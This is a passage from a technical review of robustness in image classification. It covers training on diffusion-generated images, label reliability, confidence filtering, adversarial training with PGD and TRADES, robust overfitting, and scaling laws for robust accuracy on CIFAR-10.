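Yoo and Yoon's results support the same conclusion. They used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, training networks on some styles and testing them on others. PixMix, the best method on degraded CIFAR pictures, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on this test and by 4.5 points on a similar one with office and household objects. DeepAugment lowered it by 15.4 and 23.5 points, despite its success on ImageNet-R. AugMix raised it by 2.3 and 0.3 points.

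Weather allows a closer comparison between simulated and real corruptions, because researchers can both simulate it and photograph it. Yang and colleagues tested Suppress and Diversify on six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It improved the networks' scores by an average of 4.1 points on simulated corruptions and 0.9 points on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Most of the gain on real photographs came from a single network. The network that gained the most on simulated pictures, 6.3 points, lost 0.2 points on real ones.

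## Training on generated images

The alterations described so far all modify a training photograph. They can tilt a dog, hide it in fog or blend it with a fractal, but cannot show it from behind or put it in another room. An image generator can do both, because it produces a new picture. Researchers long used generative adversarial networks for this and later moved to diffusion models, which produce better pictures.

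### From noise and a class name to a picture

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. During its training, the program takes a real picture *x₀*, draws Gaussian noise *ε* of the same size, and mixes the two:

*x_t* = √*ξ_t* · *x₀* + √(1 − *ξ_t*) · *ε*

The setting *ξ_t* falls from 1 at step 0 to nearly 0 at the last step, where almost only noise is left. The network receives *x_t*, the step *t* and the class *y*, and learns to predict the noise. A prediction *ε̂* gives an estimate of the original picture, because the formula can be solved for *x₀*:

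*x̂₀* = (*x_t* − √(1 − *ξ_t*) · *ε̂*) / √*ξ_t*

Suppose that *ξ_t* is 0.25, a pixel has the value 0.8 and the noise there is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.4 − 0.433 = −0.033. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the estimate for the pixel is 0.63.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a class name. It estimates the picture, mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before, and repeats this perhaps 50 times. The first estimates are blurry because so much noise is consistent with almost any picture, and the later ones get sharper.

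Most programs also exaggerate the effect of the class. The network predicts the noise once with the class name and once without it, and the program moves further in the direction of the difference:

*ε̂* = (1 + *w*) · *ε̂(x_t, y)* − *w* · *ε̂(x_t)*

With predictions of 0.5 and 0.3 and a guidance strength *w* of 1, the result is 0.7. Strong guidance produces typical members of the class, which tend to look alike. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports that weakening the prompt's influence made the pictures more varied and could make them more useful for training, but in a few classes they varied so much that they no longer showed the class.

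### Where the label comes from

A generated picture is usually labelled according to the request, so a picture requested as a frog is labelled "frog". Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion take a written prompt instead of a class number, which allows more varied requests. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) had a language model write captions such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom" and labelled the resulting pictures "rose".

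Other methods start from a real photograph. A program can add noise to the photograph, stop partway, and let the diffusion model remove the noise, which keeps the layout but changes the details. It can also give the generator the photograph as a prompt. *Training-Free Synthetic Data Generation with Dual IP-Adapter Guidance* (2025) does this and gives the generated image the photograph's label. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) combines a text prompt with altered copies of real photographs. On ImageNet Long-Tailed, where many classes have few photographs, it outperformed earlier methods with 135,000 fewer generated images.

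Some generators produce images without class labels, so a separate classifier has to predict them. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), a study of generated data in adversarial training, tried several classifiers and, on manual inspection, found some images that were wrongly labelled or hard even for a person to classify. Generating images from a class name removes the need for a classifier, but the label is still wrong if the generator produces something other than the requested class.

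### DiffAug

*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to a training photograph, uses a diffusion model to estimate the clean image in one denoising step, and trains the classifier on that estimate with the photograph's label. One step takes far less computation than 50. The diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet, so the method used no outside images.

The estimate is an average over all the pictures that could have produced the noisy version. If there is little noise, these pictures are all close to the original, so the copy looks much like the original. If there is a lot of noise, the average covers many different pictures, and the label can become wrong. Some heavily noised copies of a dog looked like buildings.

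The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at its highest severity and on clean ImageNet pictures. ViT-B/16 is a transformer network that divides a picture into patches.

| Training | ImageNet-C | With DiffAug | Clean | With DiffAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.87 | 20.87 | 76.15 | 75.95 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 26.72 | 29.47 | 77.53 | 77.34 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and DeepAugment | 39.52 | 41.24 | 75.81 | 75.66 |
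| ViT-B/16 | 50.75 | 52.78 | 83.71 | 83.59 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they add to those from AugMix and DeepAugment. Clean accuracy falls by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Noising and denoising pictures helps more at test time than in training. Sastry's team averaged the predictions over a test picture and nine noised-and-denoised copies of it. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 20.87% to 32.22% for the DiffAug-trained ResNet-50 and from 17.87% to 27.12% for the standard one.

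The dogs that look like buildings do little damage. Sastry and colleagues argue that this is because the mislabelled copies are also visibly poor, so the classifier can learn to be unsure about murky pictures and remain confident about sharp ones. They therefore chose not to run the full denoising process, which might have turned the same noise into a sharp building labelled "dog", with no drop in image quality to distinguish it from correctly labelled pictures.

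### Repainting generated pictures

The most detailed test of generated images as a defence against ordinary corruptions is *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025). They started with one million generated images per dataset. On each pass through the data, they replaced about half of the real images with the same number of generated ones, drawn at random.

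The team then repainted some of the pictures, real and generated, in the style of one of 1,000 paintings. A network called an encoder turns the picture into lists of internal values, or features. For each feature *c*, the program replaces the mean *μ(c)* and standard deviation *σ(c)* with those of the painting *s*:

*σ(s)* · (*c* − *μ(c)*) / *σ(c)* + *μ(s)*

A second network turns the new features back into a picture, which keeps the original picture's shapes but takes on the painting's colours and textures. Finally, the program applies TrivialAugment to many of the pictures. The next table shows percentage accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training pictures.

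| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Generated images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Repainting and TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100, generated images alone are a weak defence, adding about 3 points of corruption robustness compared with 17 for TrivialAugment. When added to repainting and TrivialAugment, they improve corruption robustness by only 1.5 points and clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

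The benefit is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, and Siedel and colleagues suggest that harder datasets gain more. Another explanation is that the Tiny ImageNet generator was trained on the full ImageNet, so its pictures probably carried information from real photographs that the classifier would not otherwise have had. The CIFAR generators had no such advantage. Sastry's team cite a result that is consistent with this, in which pictures from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet did not help an ImageNet classifier.

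With longer training, added noise and randomly erased patches, the method reached 93.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100. The previous leader, NoisyMix, which uses no generated images, reached 92.8% and 72.8% when the team trained it for equally long. The gains are real but small. In most comparisons the team reported the best of three runs. They also tuned the settings on validation images that the generator had been trained on, which they say led them to overestimate the best share of generated images. Repainting makes each pass through the data take about 2.7 times as long. Adding mixup and CutMix to the method lowered corruption robustness on CIFAR-100 by 2.5 points.

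The study also casts doubt on the usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. To compute it, a program passes the real and the generated pictures through a trained network and records the mean *μ* and covariance matrix *C* of the features in each set. The score comes from

‖*μ* − *μ′*‖² + tr(*C* + *C′* − 2(*CC′*)^½)

and is zero when the two sets have the same means and covariances. Repainting changes exactly these statistics, so it ruins the score. On CIFAR-100, FID was 3.3 for the generated pictures as they were and 13.1 when half of them had been repainted, yet corruption robustness was highest at that second setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained only on generated pictures was most robust when all of them were repainted, with an FID of 39.

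Siedel's team think repainting helps because it replaces the generator's unrealistic textures but keeps its shapes, which are better. Their best settings fit this explanation because they apply more repainting to generated CIFAR pictures than to real ones.

### Real photographs from the generator's own training set

A generator can only recombine what it learned from its training pictures, so those pictures might be more useful than the generated ones. Geng's team tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training set, LAION-2B, was public. They built one collection by generating pictures of each class and another by searching LAION-2B for captions that matched the class. They then fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, on each collection.

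A classifier using CLIP's features identified aircraft models in photographs with 64.9% accuracy before CLIP was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. Using 500,000 generated images only matched using 15,000 retrieved photographs, and adding generated images to the retrieved photographs gave worse results than the photographs alone. On ImageNet, fine-tuning on generated images lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures directly from the class names.

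Some of the damage comes from how the generator renders fine detail. Geng and colleagues passed the retrieved photographs partway through Stable Diffusion, which kept their content but added its typical blurs and distortions. Any amount of this lowered accuracy on aircraft, while a fair amount did little harm on ImageNet. But even quite heavily distorted photographs were better training material than fully generated ones, so the content must matter too. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, and many of the generated ones had the wrong engines or wheels, so the label "Airbus A320" hardly fits them, though "aeroplane" still does.

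This comparison is possible only if the generator's training set is available, and Geng's team measured accuracy, not robustness. Their generator dates from 2022, and *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that newer generators produced worse training data. The team used thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each produced 100,000 pictures covering 200 ImageNet classes, and the team trained a ResNet-50 on each collection alone and tested it on real photographs. Training on real photographs gave 73.0% accuracy. With the class name as the prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 45.5%, Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) gave 39.4%, Flux-dev (2024) gave 19.3% and Qwen-Image (2025) gave 9.9%.

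The decline is less steady than the paper's summary suggests, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two older versions from 2023. But the newest models clearly do worse, probably because their pictures lack variety. Given only a class name, they tend to put one clear object in the middle of a plain or blurred background. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% on further pictures from the same model. Detailed captions helped the newer models a lot, but the team took those captions from real training photographs, which someone who needs generated data may not have.

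Captions did little to improve textures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers only on depth maps, which show shape without surface, and others only on tiny patches. The gap between generated and real pictures was smaller for depth maps than for patches. This result, from different generators and a different test, supports Siedel's explanation of why repainting works. Part of the texture problem comes from compression, because text-to-image models usually work on a compressed version of the picture. When the team only compressed and restored the real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressor, accuracy on the finest detail fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

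Other recent work is more favourable. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) claims that classifiers trained only on generated images can match those trained on real ones, and in several cases beat them, if the generator is first adapted to the task. This does not contradict the results for unadapted generators, but adapting a generator is much less convenient than typing in a class name. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, instead adapted the generated images to the classifier. Their classifiers, trained without real photographs, did up to 15% better than ones trained on real data when tested on ImageNet-R and on sketches. Generated images can therefore have an advantage on unfamiliar styles that a test on ordinary photographs would not show.

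### Pictures that do not match the request

A generator trained on wrong labels will produce wrongly labelled pictures. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (December 2025), Peng and Jin trained class-conditional diffusion models on CIFAR pictures after giving some of them random wrong labels. They then generated pictures of randomly chosen classes and used a separate classifier to label them. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the classifier's label matched the requested class, and each generator's FID.

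| Wrong labels in training | CIFAR-10, match | CIFAR-10, FID | CIFAR-100, match | CIFAR-100, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 3.49 | 65.2 | 5.38 |
| 9% | 84.2 | 3.68 | 54.3 | 5.70 |
| 33% | 57.9 | 3.66 | 30.4 | 6.12 |
| 50% | 40.6 | 3.62 | 17.0 | 6.28 |

With half the labels wrong, most of the generated CIFAR-10 images no longer matched the requested class, but FID had barely changed. The FID formula doesn't use labels, so swapping the labels of all the cats and dogs in a collection would leave its FID the same. The matching rates are approximate because the separate classifier makes mistakes. These mistakes probably explain much of the low 65.2% matching rate on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

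An ordinary classifier suffered much less from the same treatment. With half its CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it still reached 85.4% accuracy, down from 95.3%. Peng and Jin attribute the difference to how much information each kind of model has to work with, but part of it follows from how the models use labels. If half of the cat pictures carry wrong labels, spread evenly over the nine other classes, "cat" is still by far the most common label for a cat, and a classifier returns the most likely label. A generator asked for a cat draws from all the images labelled "cat", half of which show something else. A generator that copied this mixture faithfully would achieve a match of roughly 47% on CIFAR-10, not far above the 40.6% observed. On CIFAR-100 it would achieve 33%, so the actual generator did worse there than copying alone predicts.

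The classifier's tolerance disappears when the errors are systematic. When Peng and Jin again made half the labels wrong, but this time always replaced a given class with the same other class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 40.7%. A generator's errors may well be systematic. The prompt "crane" can produce birds when the class is a building machine, and generating more images will not correct the error.

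Li, Mao and Matsui (September 2025), in *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images*, start from the opposite assumption. They write that generated pictures inherently carry accurate labels, which come from the prompt, and they use these pictures to correct wrong labels in real datasets. For each class, they generated 100 pictures with the prompt "A photo of" and the class name, and averaged the pictures' features into a reference point. They then compared real pictures with these points and used the results, along with a classifier's predictions, to find better labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 70% wrong labels, the method raised accuracy from 40.3% to 54.1%, which would be hard to explain if the reference points were badly wrong.

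The two papers can both be right, because their conditions differ in several ways:

- Li's team used SDXL-Turbo, a general text-to-image model, and nobody had corrupted its training labels on purpose. Peng and Jin's generators had only the corrupted labels to learn from.
- CIFAR classes such as "ship" and "frog" are broad and mostly unambiguous. Geng's aircraft show that a prompt can be reliable for "aeroplane" and unreliable for one model of aeroplane.
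- An average over 100 pictures hardly moves if a few of them are wrong. A classifier that trains on the pictures individually has to fit each error.

Reliable labels also trade off against variety. In Adamkiewicz's tests, a classifier trained only on SDXL-Turbo's pictures reached 10.3% accuracy on real photographs. Pictures that are all typical of their class are useful as a reference point but work poorly as a training set, and Li and colleagues themselves advise against training on them directly. The claim that prompted images have reliable labels is therefore strongest for broad classes and typical pictures, and weakens as a developer asks for more unusual ones.

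### Filtering by confidence, and what it throws away

The common safeguard is to let another network check each picture. *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a clear version. CLIP compares the generated picture with the name of every class and turns the scores into probabilities *p_c*. The program discards the picture if the requested class does not have the highest probability. It then measures how unsure CLIP is by the entropy

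*H* = −(1 / log *C*) Σ_c *p_c* log *p_c*

where *C* is the number of classes, and discards the picture if *H* is above a threshold. *H* is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, a picture that scores 95% cat and 5% dog has an *H* of 0.09, and one that scores 55% cat and 45% dog has an *H* of 0.30. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the first and removes the second, even if both show cats. The program generates replacements until it has enough pictures.

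Variants differ mainly in how they check the generated images. Geng's team kept the 30% of images in each class with the highest CLIP similarity to the class name. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to answer fixed questions about the background, colour or texture.

Such filters catch obvious errors, such as a picture labelled "dog" with no dog in it, but the measured benefit is often small. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) removed the 10%, 25% or 50% of its generated pictures with the lowest CLIP similarity and found no consistent improvement. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, filtering added 0.1% to robust accuracy.

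One reason may be that a confidence filter removes useful pictures along with wrong ones. A cat seen from behind, or half hidden by a curtain, gets a low score because it is unusual, and a classifier that already recognises ordinary cats has the most to learn from such a picture. Experiments by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues support this. They trained a classifier on generated pictures until its accuracy stopped rising, then steered the diffusion model towards pictures for which the classifier's predictions had high entropy, the kind a confidence filter is designed to discard. They added these to the training set and continued training. On ImageNet, this gave higher accuracy than a fixed set of 13 million generated pictures, while using about a tenth as many.

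They also prove that a simple linear classifier can reach a given accuracy with fewer examples if it is trained on examples near the decision boundary. But they assume that every example is labelled correctly, however close to the boundary it lies. Steering a real generator towards uncertainty could also push a picture into another class, and one cannot tell how often this happens from the proof or from a rise in average accuracy.

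The two methods conflict only partly, because they measure the uncertainty of different networks. Filtering uses CLIP, whereas Askari-Hemmat's team used the classifier being trained. A picture that CLIP confidently classifies as a cat, but about which the classifier is uncertain, is probably both correctly labelled and informative. Keeping such pictures would avoid much of the loss from filtering, at least for classes that CLIP can tell apart. Another option is to select pictures as a set rather than one by one. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) describes a procedure that picks generated CIFAR-100 pictures so that the spread of their features in each class is as close as possible to that of the 500 real ones. This allows unusual examples in about the same proportion as in the real data.

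## Augmentation against deliberate attacks

A tester can check a classifier's robustness to rotation by trying several hundred combinations of angle and shift, but a pixel attack allows far more combinations. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who can raise or lower each one by 8 steps out of 255 has 2³⁰⁷² combinations, even without the smaller steps in between. Random augmentation tries a handful of these for each picture, and nearly all of them are harmless.

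In the weighted-sum account from Goodfellow's team, the effects of random changes to many pixels largely cancel out. With 3,072 weights of equal size, the chance that changes with random signs produce even half of the worst possible shift is less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁶. Adding random noise to training images will therefore practically never produce a copy that resembles an attack.

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in real networks, which are not weighted sums, in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with various kinds of augmentation. Random changes of a small fixed size altered the networks' answers in roughly 0.3% to 1% of cases. An attacker with the same limit raised the error rate to somewhere between 50% and 95%. In one version of the test, that limit was a single step out of 255.

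Training on more ordinary pictures improves robustness to attacks only slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Their attacks were visible changes, such as coloured geometric masks and artistic renderings, and did not use the gradient of the loss. On the fitted trend, ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest. This trend may overstate the benefit of more data, because the networks trained on more data also tended to be larger.

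### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random copy with the most damaging one that the program can find. Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over altered copies. Adversarial training minimises the largest loss within the limit:

min_θ (1/*n*) Σᵢ max_δ *L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)*, where no entry of *δ* exceeds *ε*

The worst-of-ten training that Engstrom's team used against rotations approximates the same kind of objective by trying ten random changes. For pixel changes that would be useless, so the program follows the slope of the loss instead. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this the standard method in 2018, using an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the step

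*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L(θ, x*ₖ*, y)*))

Each step moves every value by *α* in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255. The table shows one step for four pixel values, with *ε* = 8 and *α* = 2.

| Original | Before the step | Sign of the slope | After moving by 2 | After projection |
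|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 150 | 147 | − | 145 | 145 |
| 200 | 192 | − | 190 | 192 |
| 254 | 254 | + | 256 | 255 |

The first value may not exceed 108 and the third may not fall below 192, so the projection cancels part or all of their moves. The second value has not reached its limit. The fourth reaches the top of the brightness scale.

Programs usually take ten such steps. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, which assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the limit. Small steps let the attack correct its direction as the slope changes, and ten steps of 2 can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The program then holds the altered picture fixed and updates the parameters as in ordinary training, using the original label.

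The search adds a lot of computation to training. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training update with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

This training does protect networks, though. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list results for a medium-sized network trained this way on CIFAR-10 without extra pictures. Its accuracy was 84.6% on clean pictures and, under AutoAttack, 78.6% when each value could move by 2 steps and 55.3% when each could move by 8. A weaker attack made the ordinary networks of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues misclassify about half of their test pictures or more with a change of a single step. The networks differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

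Most of the recent studies use a variant called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Its loss has two parts:

*L(θ, x, y)* + *β* · KL(*p(x)*‖*p(x′)*)

The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second resembles AugMix's consistency loss and penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean picture *x* and the attacked picture *x′*. The setting *β* sets the weight given to steadiness relative to accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Raising *β* from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4%. Raising it to 8 lowered clean accuracy by another 0.9 points without improving robust accuracy.

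The same idea can strengthen other kinds of augmentation. AugMax, which Haotao Wang and colleagues published in 2021, uses AugMix's chains of operations but searches for the mixing weights that raise the loss most instead of drawing them at random. It is meant to improve robustness to corruptions, so its purpose is closer to that of worst-of-ten training than to that of a defence against pixel attacks.

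### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train for a long time without losing test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall after a certain point, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter named this pattern robust overfitting in 2020.

In one run by Wang and colleagues without extra pictures, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 54.4% after 91 passes through the data to 45.3% after 400. By then, the network's robust accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. The simplest remedy is early stopping: measuring robust accuracy on held-out pictures during training and keeping the version of the network that scores best.

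Researchers still dispute the cause, but a shortage of data is the most popular explanation, and experiments by Wang's team support it. The team added pictures from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. Each pass still used 50,000 pictures, about 30% of them real, so the extra pictures did not lengthen training. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Generated pictures | At the best point | At the end |
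|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 50,000 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 200,000 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| 500,000 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Half a million generated pictures eliminate the overfitting. Adding more brings only small gains at this length of training, but a network with plenty of pictures can also train for longer. With 20 million generated pictures and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 passes to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated pictures, increasing the training from 400 to 800 passes made the result slightly worse.

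### The dispute over ordinary augmentation

Rice's team and others found that stronger augmentation methods used to reduce overfitting, such as Cutout and mixup, did no better than mild random crops combined with early stopping. The stronger methods slowed the decline in robust accuracy without raising its peak.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found a way to make augmentation pay. They combined it with weight averaging, which keeps a second set of parameters *θ′* and nudges it towards the current ones after each update:

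*θ′* ← *τθ′* + (1 − *τ*)*θ*

With *τ* = 0.999, *θ′* is roughly an average over the last thousand updates, or about ten passes through the data in these experiments. The averaged network classifies the test pictures. It works somewhat like a vote among recent versions of the network, so it helps most when all those versions are good. With crops alone, the recent versions got steadily worse once overfitting began, and so did the average. With CutMix, the recent versions held steady, and the average kept improving until the end of training.

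Over ten runs each, the small network's robust accuracy averaged 54.4% with crops and 57.5% with CutMix. The runs varied by only a few tenths of a point, so the gain is reliable. Mixup added less than a point. AutoAugment and RandAugment raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, perhaps because their designers had tuned them for clean images.

Two years later, Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of augmentation on a network also trained on a million generated images. Plain crops and mirroring gave 63.35% robust accuracy. The alternatives ranged from 62.81% for CutMix to 63.30% for Cutout, and a method designed for adversarial training reached only 63.24%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.12 points, so Cutout did about as well as crops and mirroring, and CutMix did slightly worse.

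Wang's team say this contradicts earlier research and suggest that the benefit of augmentation may depend on implementation details. The earlier figures allow a simpler interpretation. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for networks with 36 million and 267 million parameters. All rows except the last come from Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Extra pictures | Network | Crops | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
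| None | Small | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| None | Large | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| 1 million generated | Small | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| 1 million generated | Large | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| 500,000 real | Small | 63.1 | 62.1 |
| 500,000 real | Large | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| 1 million generated (Wang and colleagues) | Small | 63.4 | 62.8 |

CutMix adds about three points when real pictures are scarce. With plenty of extra pictures, it adds nothing to the small network and may harm it. Wang's team tested the augmentations only on the small network, where Rebuffi's team had also seen no gain. Rebuffi's team suggests that a small network lacks the capacity to use both the extra pictures and the CutMix blends. Their large network gained 0.6 to 0.7 points, but they did not repeat those runs ten times, so some of that gain could be luck.

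Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues addressed a different question from the one in this dispute, because they used no adversarial training. For each augmentation method, they varied the probability of altering a training picture from 0.1 to 1.0, then attacked the trained networks. Used alone, mixup and CutMix made the networks considerably easier to attack than no augmentation did, and this effect grew with the probability. A mixture of rotation, mirroring and colour changes made them harder to attack, and its probability mattered less. Adding mixup or CutMix to that mixture still left the networks harder to attack than no augmentation did, but didn't improve on the mixture alone.

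From this they reject the claim that the newer methods increase adversarial robustness. That conclusion holds for ordinary training and very small attacks. It does not apply to the three-point gain from adding CutMix to adversarial training, where training on attacked images provides the protection and CutMix only slows overfitting. The warning is useful to developers who do not plan to use adversarial training, because CutMix improved clean accuracy in the same networks that it made easier to attack, and anyone who checked only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement.

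### Generated pictures and robust accuracy

Generated pictures have brought larger gains than any rearrangement of the originals. To explain this, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from each kind of augmentation and looked for the most similar picture to each among the CIFAR-10 training set, the test set and the other augmented pictures. For mixup, the nearest picture was in the training set 96% of the time and in the test set 0.3%. For CutMix, the figures were 84% and 4%. Pictures from a diffusion model were about as likely to be nearest to a training picture (22%) as to a test picture (20%). By this measure, the diffusion model's pictures are new examples, whereas those from mixup and CutMix stay close to what the network has already seen.

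Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, did this in three steps. They trained a generator and a non-robust classifier on the original pictures, used the classifier to label the generated pictures, and then adversarially trained a new network on both sets. The method resembles the robust self-training that Raghunathan's team analysed, but uses a generator instead of unlabelled photographs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 66.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier network without outside data.

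Added pictures can help even when they do not look real. Gowal and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training pictures of each class and drew 100,000 samples per class, which look like little more than coloured blurs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points when these samples made up one picture in five. This gain is small and was the largest from several mixtures, but every mixture with between 50% and 90% real pictures did better than real pictures alone. Mixtures with less than 50% real pictures did worse.

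Most of the progress since has come from better generators, more images and more computing power. The table shows the progress of large networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is in per cent, and attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

| Study | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier network without outside data (2020) | None | 85.3 | 57.1 |
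| Rebuffi and colleagues, with CutMix | 1 million | 88.5 | 64.2 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |

Wang and colleagues changed little except the generator and the length of training. They attribute the improvement to image quality, measured by FID. When they stopped the generator after only five denoising steps, FID was 35.5 and the small network reached 57.8% robust accuracy. With ten steps, FID fell to 2.5 and robust accuracy rose to 62.8%. With twenty steps, FID was 1.8 and robust accuracy was 63.4%.

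However, FID can't be the whole explanation. The same study includes a version of the generator that doesn't use class names, so a classifier has to label its pictures afterwards. With twenty steps, its pictures had a better FID (1.96) than the ten-step pictures made from class names, but robust accuracy was lower, at 62.5% against 62.8%. The difference is small, but FID doesn't take labels into account, and less reliable labels would explain it.

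### A scaling law that levels off near 90%

If each new record needs more pictures, it is natural to ask where the trend leads. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trained more than two hundred combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10 and fitted formulas to the results. One of them predicts the test loss under attack from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training pictures *D*:

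loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. The constant *E* is the loss that remains with an infinite network and infinite data. In this version, *B* and *E* also depend on the FID of the generated pictures, so worse pictures make the loss fall more slowly and raise its minimum.

A developer can use the formula to divide a fixed amount of computation between *N* and *D*. For good generated pictures, the best *N* grows as the computation to the power 0.48 and the best *D* as the computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, the network should have about 9 times as many parameters and train on about 11 times as many pictures. According to the formula, the record network of Wang's team was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with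 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more pictures, and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point higher. Because the prediction came before the test, the result is good evidence for the formula within the range of existing networks.

Their largest network reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples, including real CIFAR-10 pictures and repeats of about 300 million distinct generated ones.

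Even with perfect generated pictures, robust accuracy is forecast to level off at about 90%. This is close to the team's estimate for people, who also misname some attacked pictures because these no longer show the labelled class. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record run. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

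The forecast extrapolates at least a hundred million times beyond the data, so it calls for caution, especially about the exact height of the ceiling. The experiments cover one small dataset, one family of networks and one training method. But whether the curve flattens at 88% or 93%, robust accuracy rises so slowly with computation that most of the remaining improvement would have to come from a better method.

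### Using the generator's internal features

Huang and colleagues, at National Taiwan University, propose one such improvement. A diffusion model computes many intermediate values while it removes noise from a picture, and these values carry information about what the picture shows. In the new method, the classifier trains on attacked pictures as before, but a small additional network also tries to predict the diffusion model's internal values for the clean picture from the classifier's own. The loss becomes

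adversarial loss − *λ* · similarity

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual values, and *λ* is 1.2. After training, the developer discards the diffusion model and the additional network, so classifying a picture takes no longer than before.

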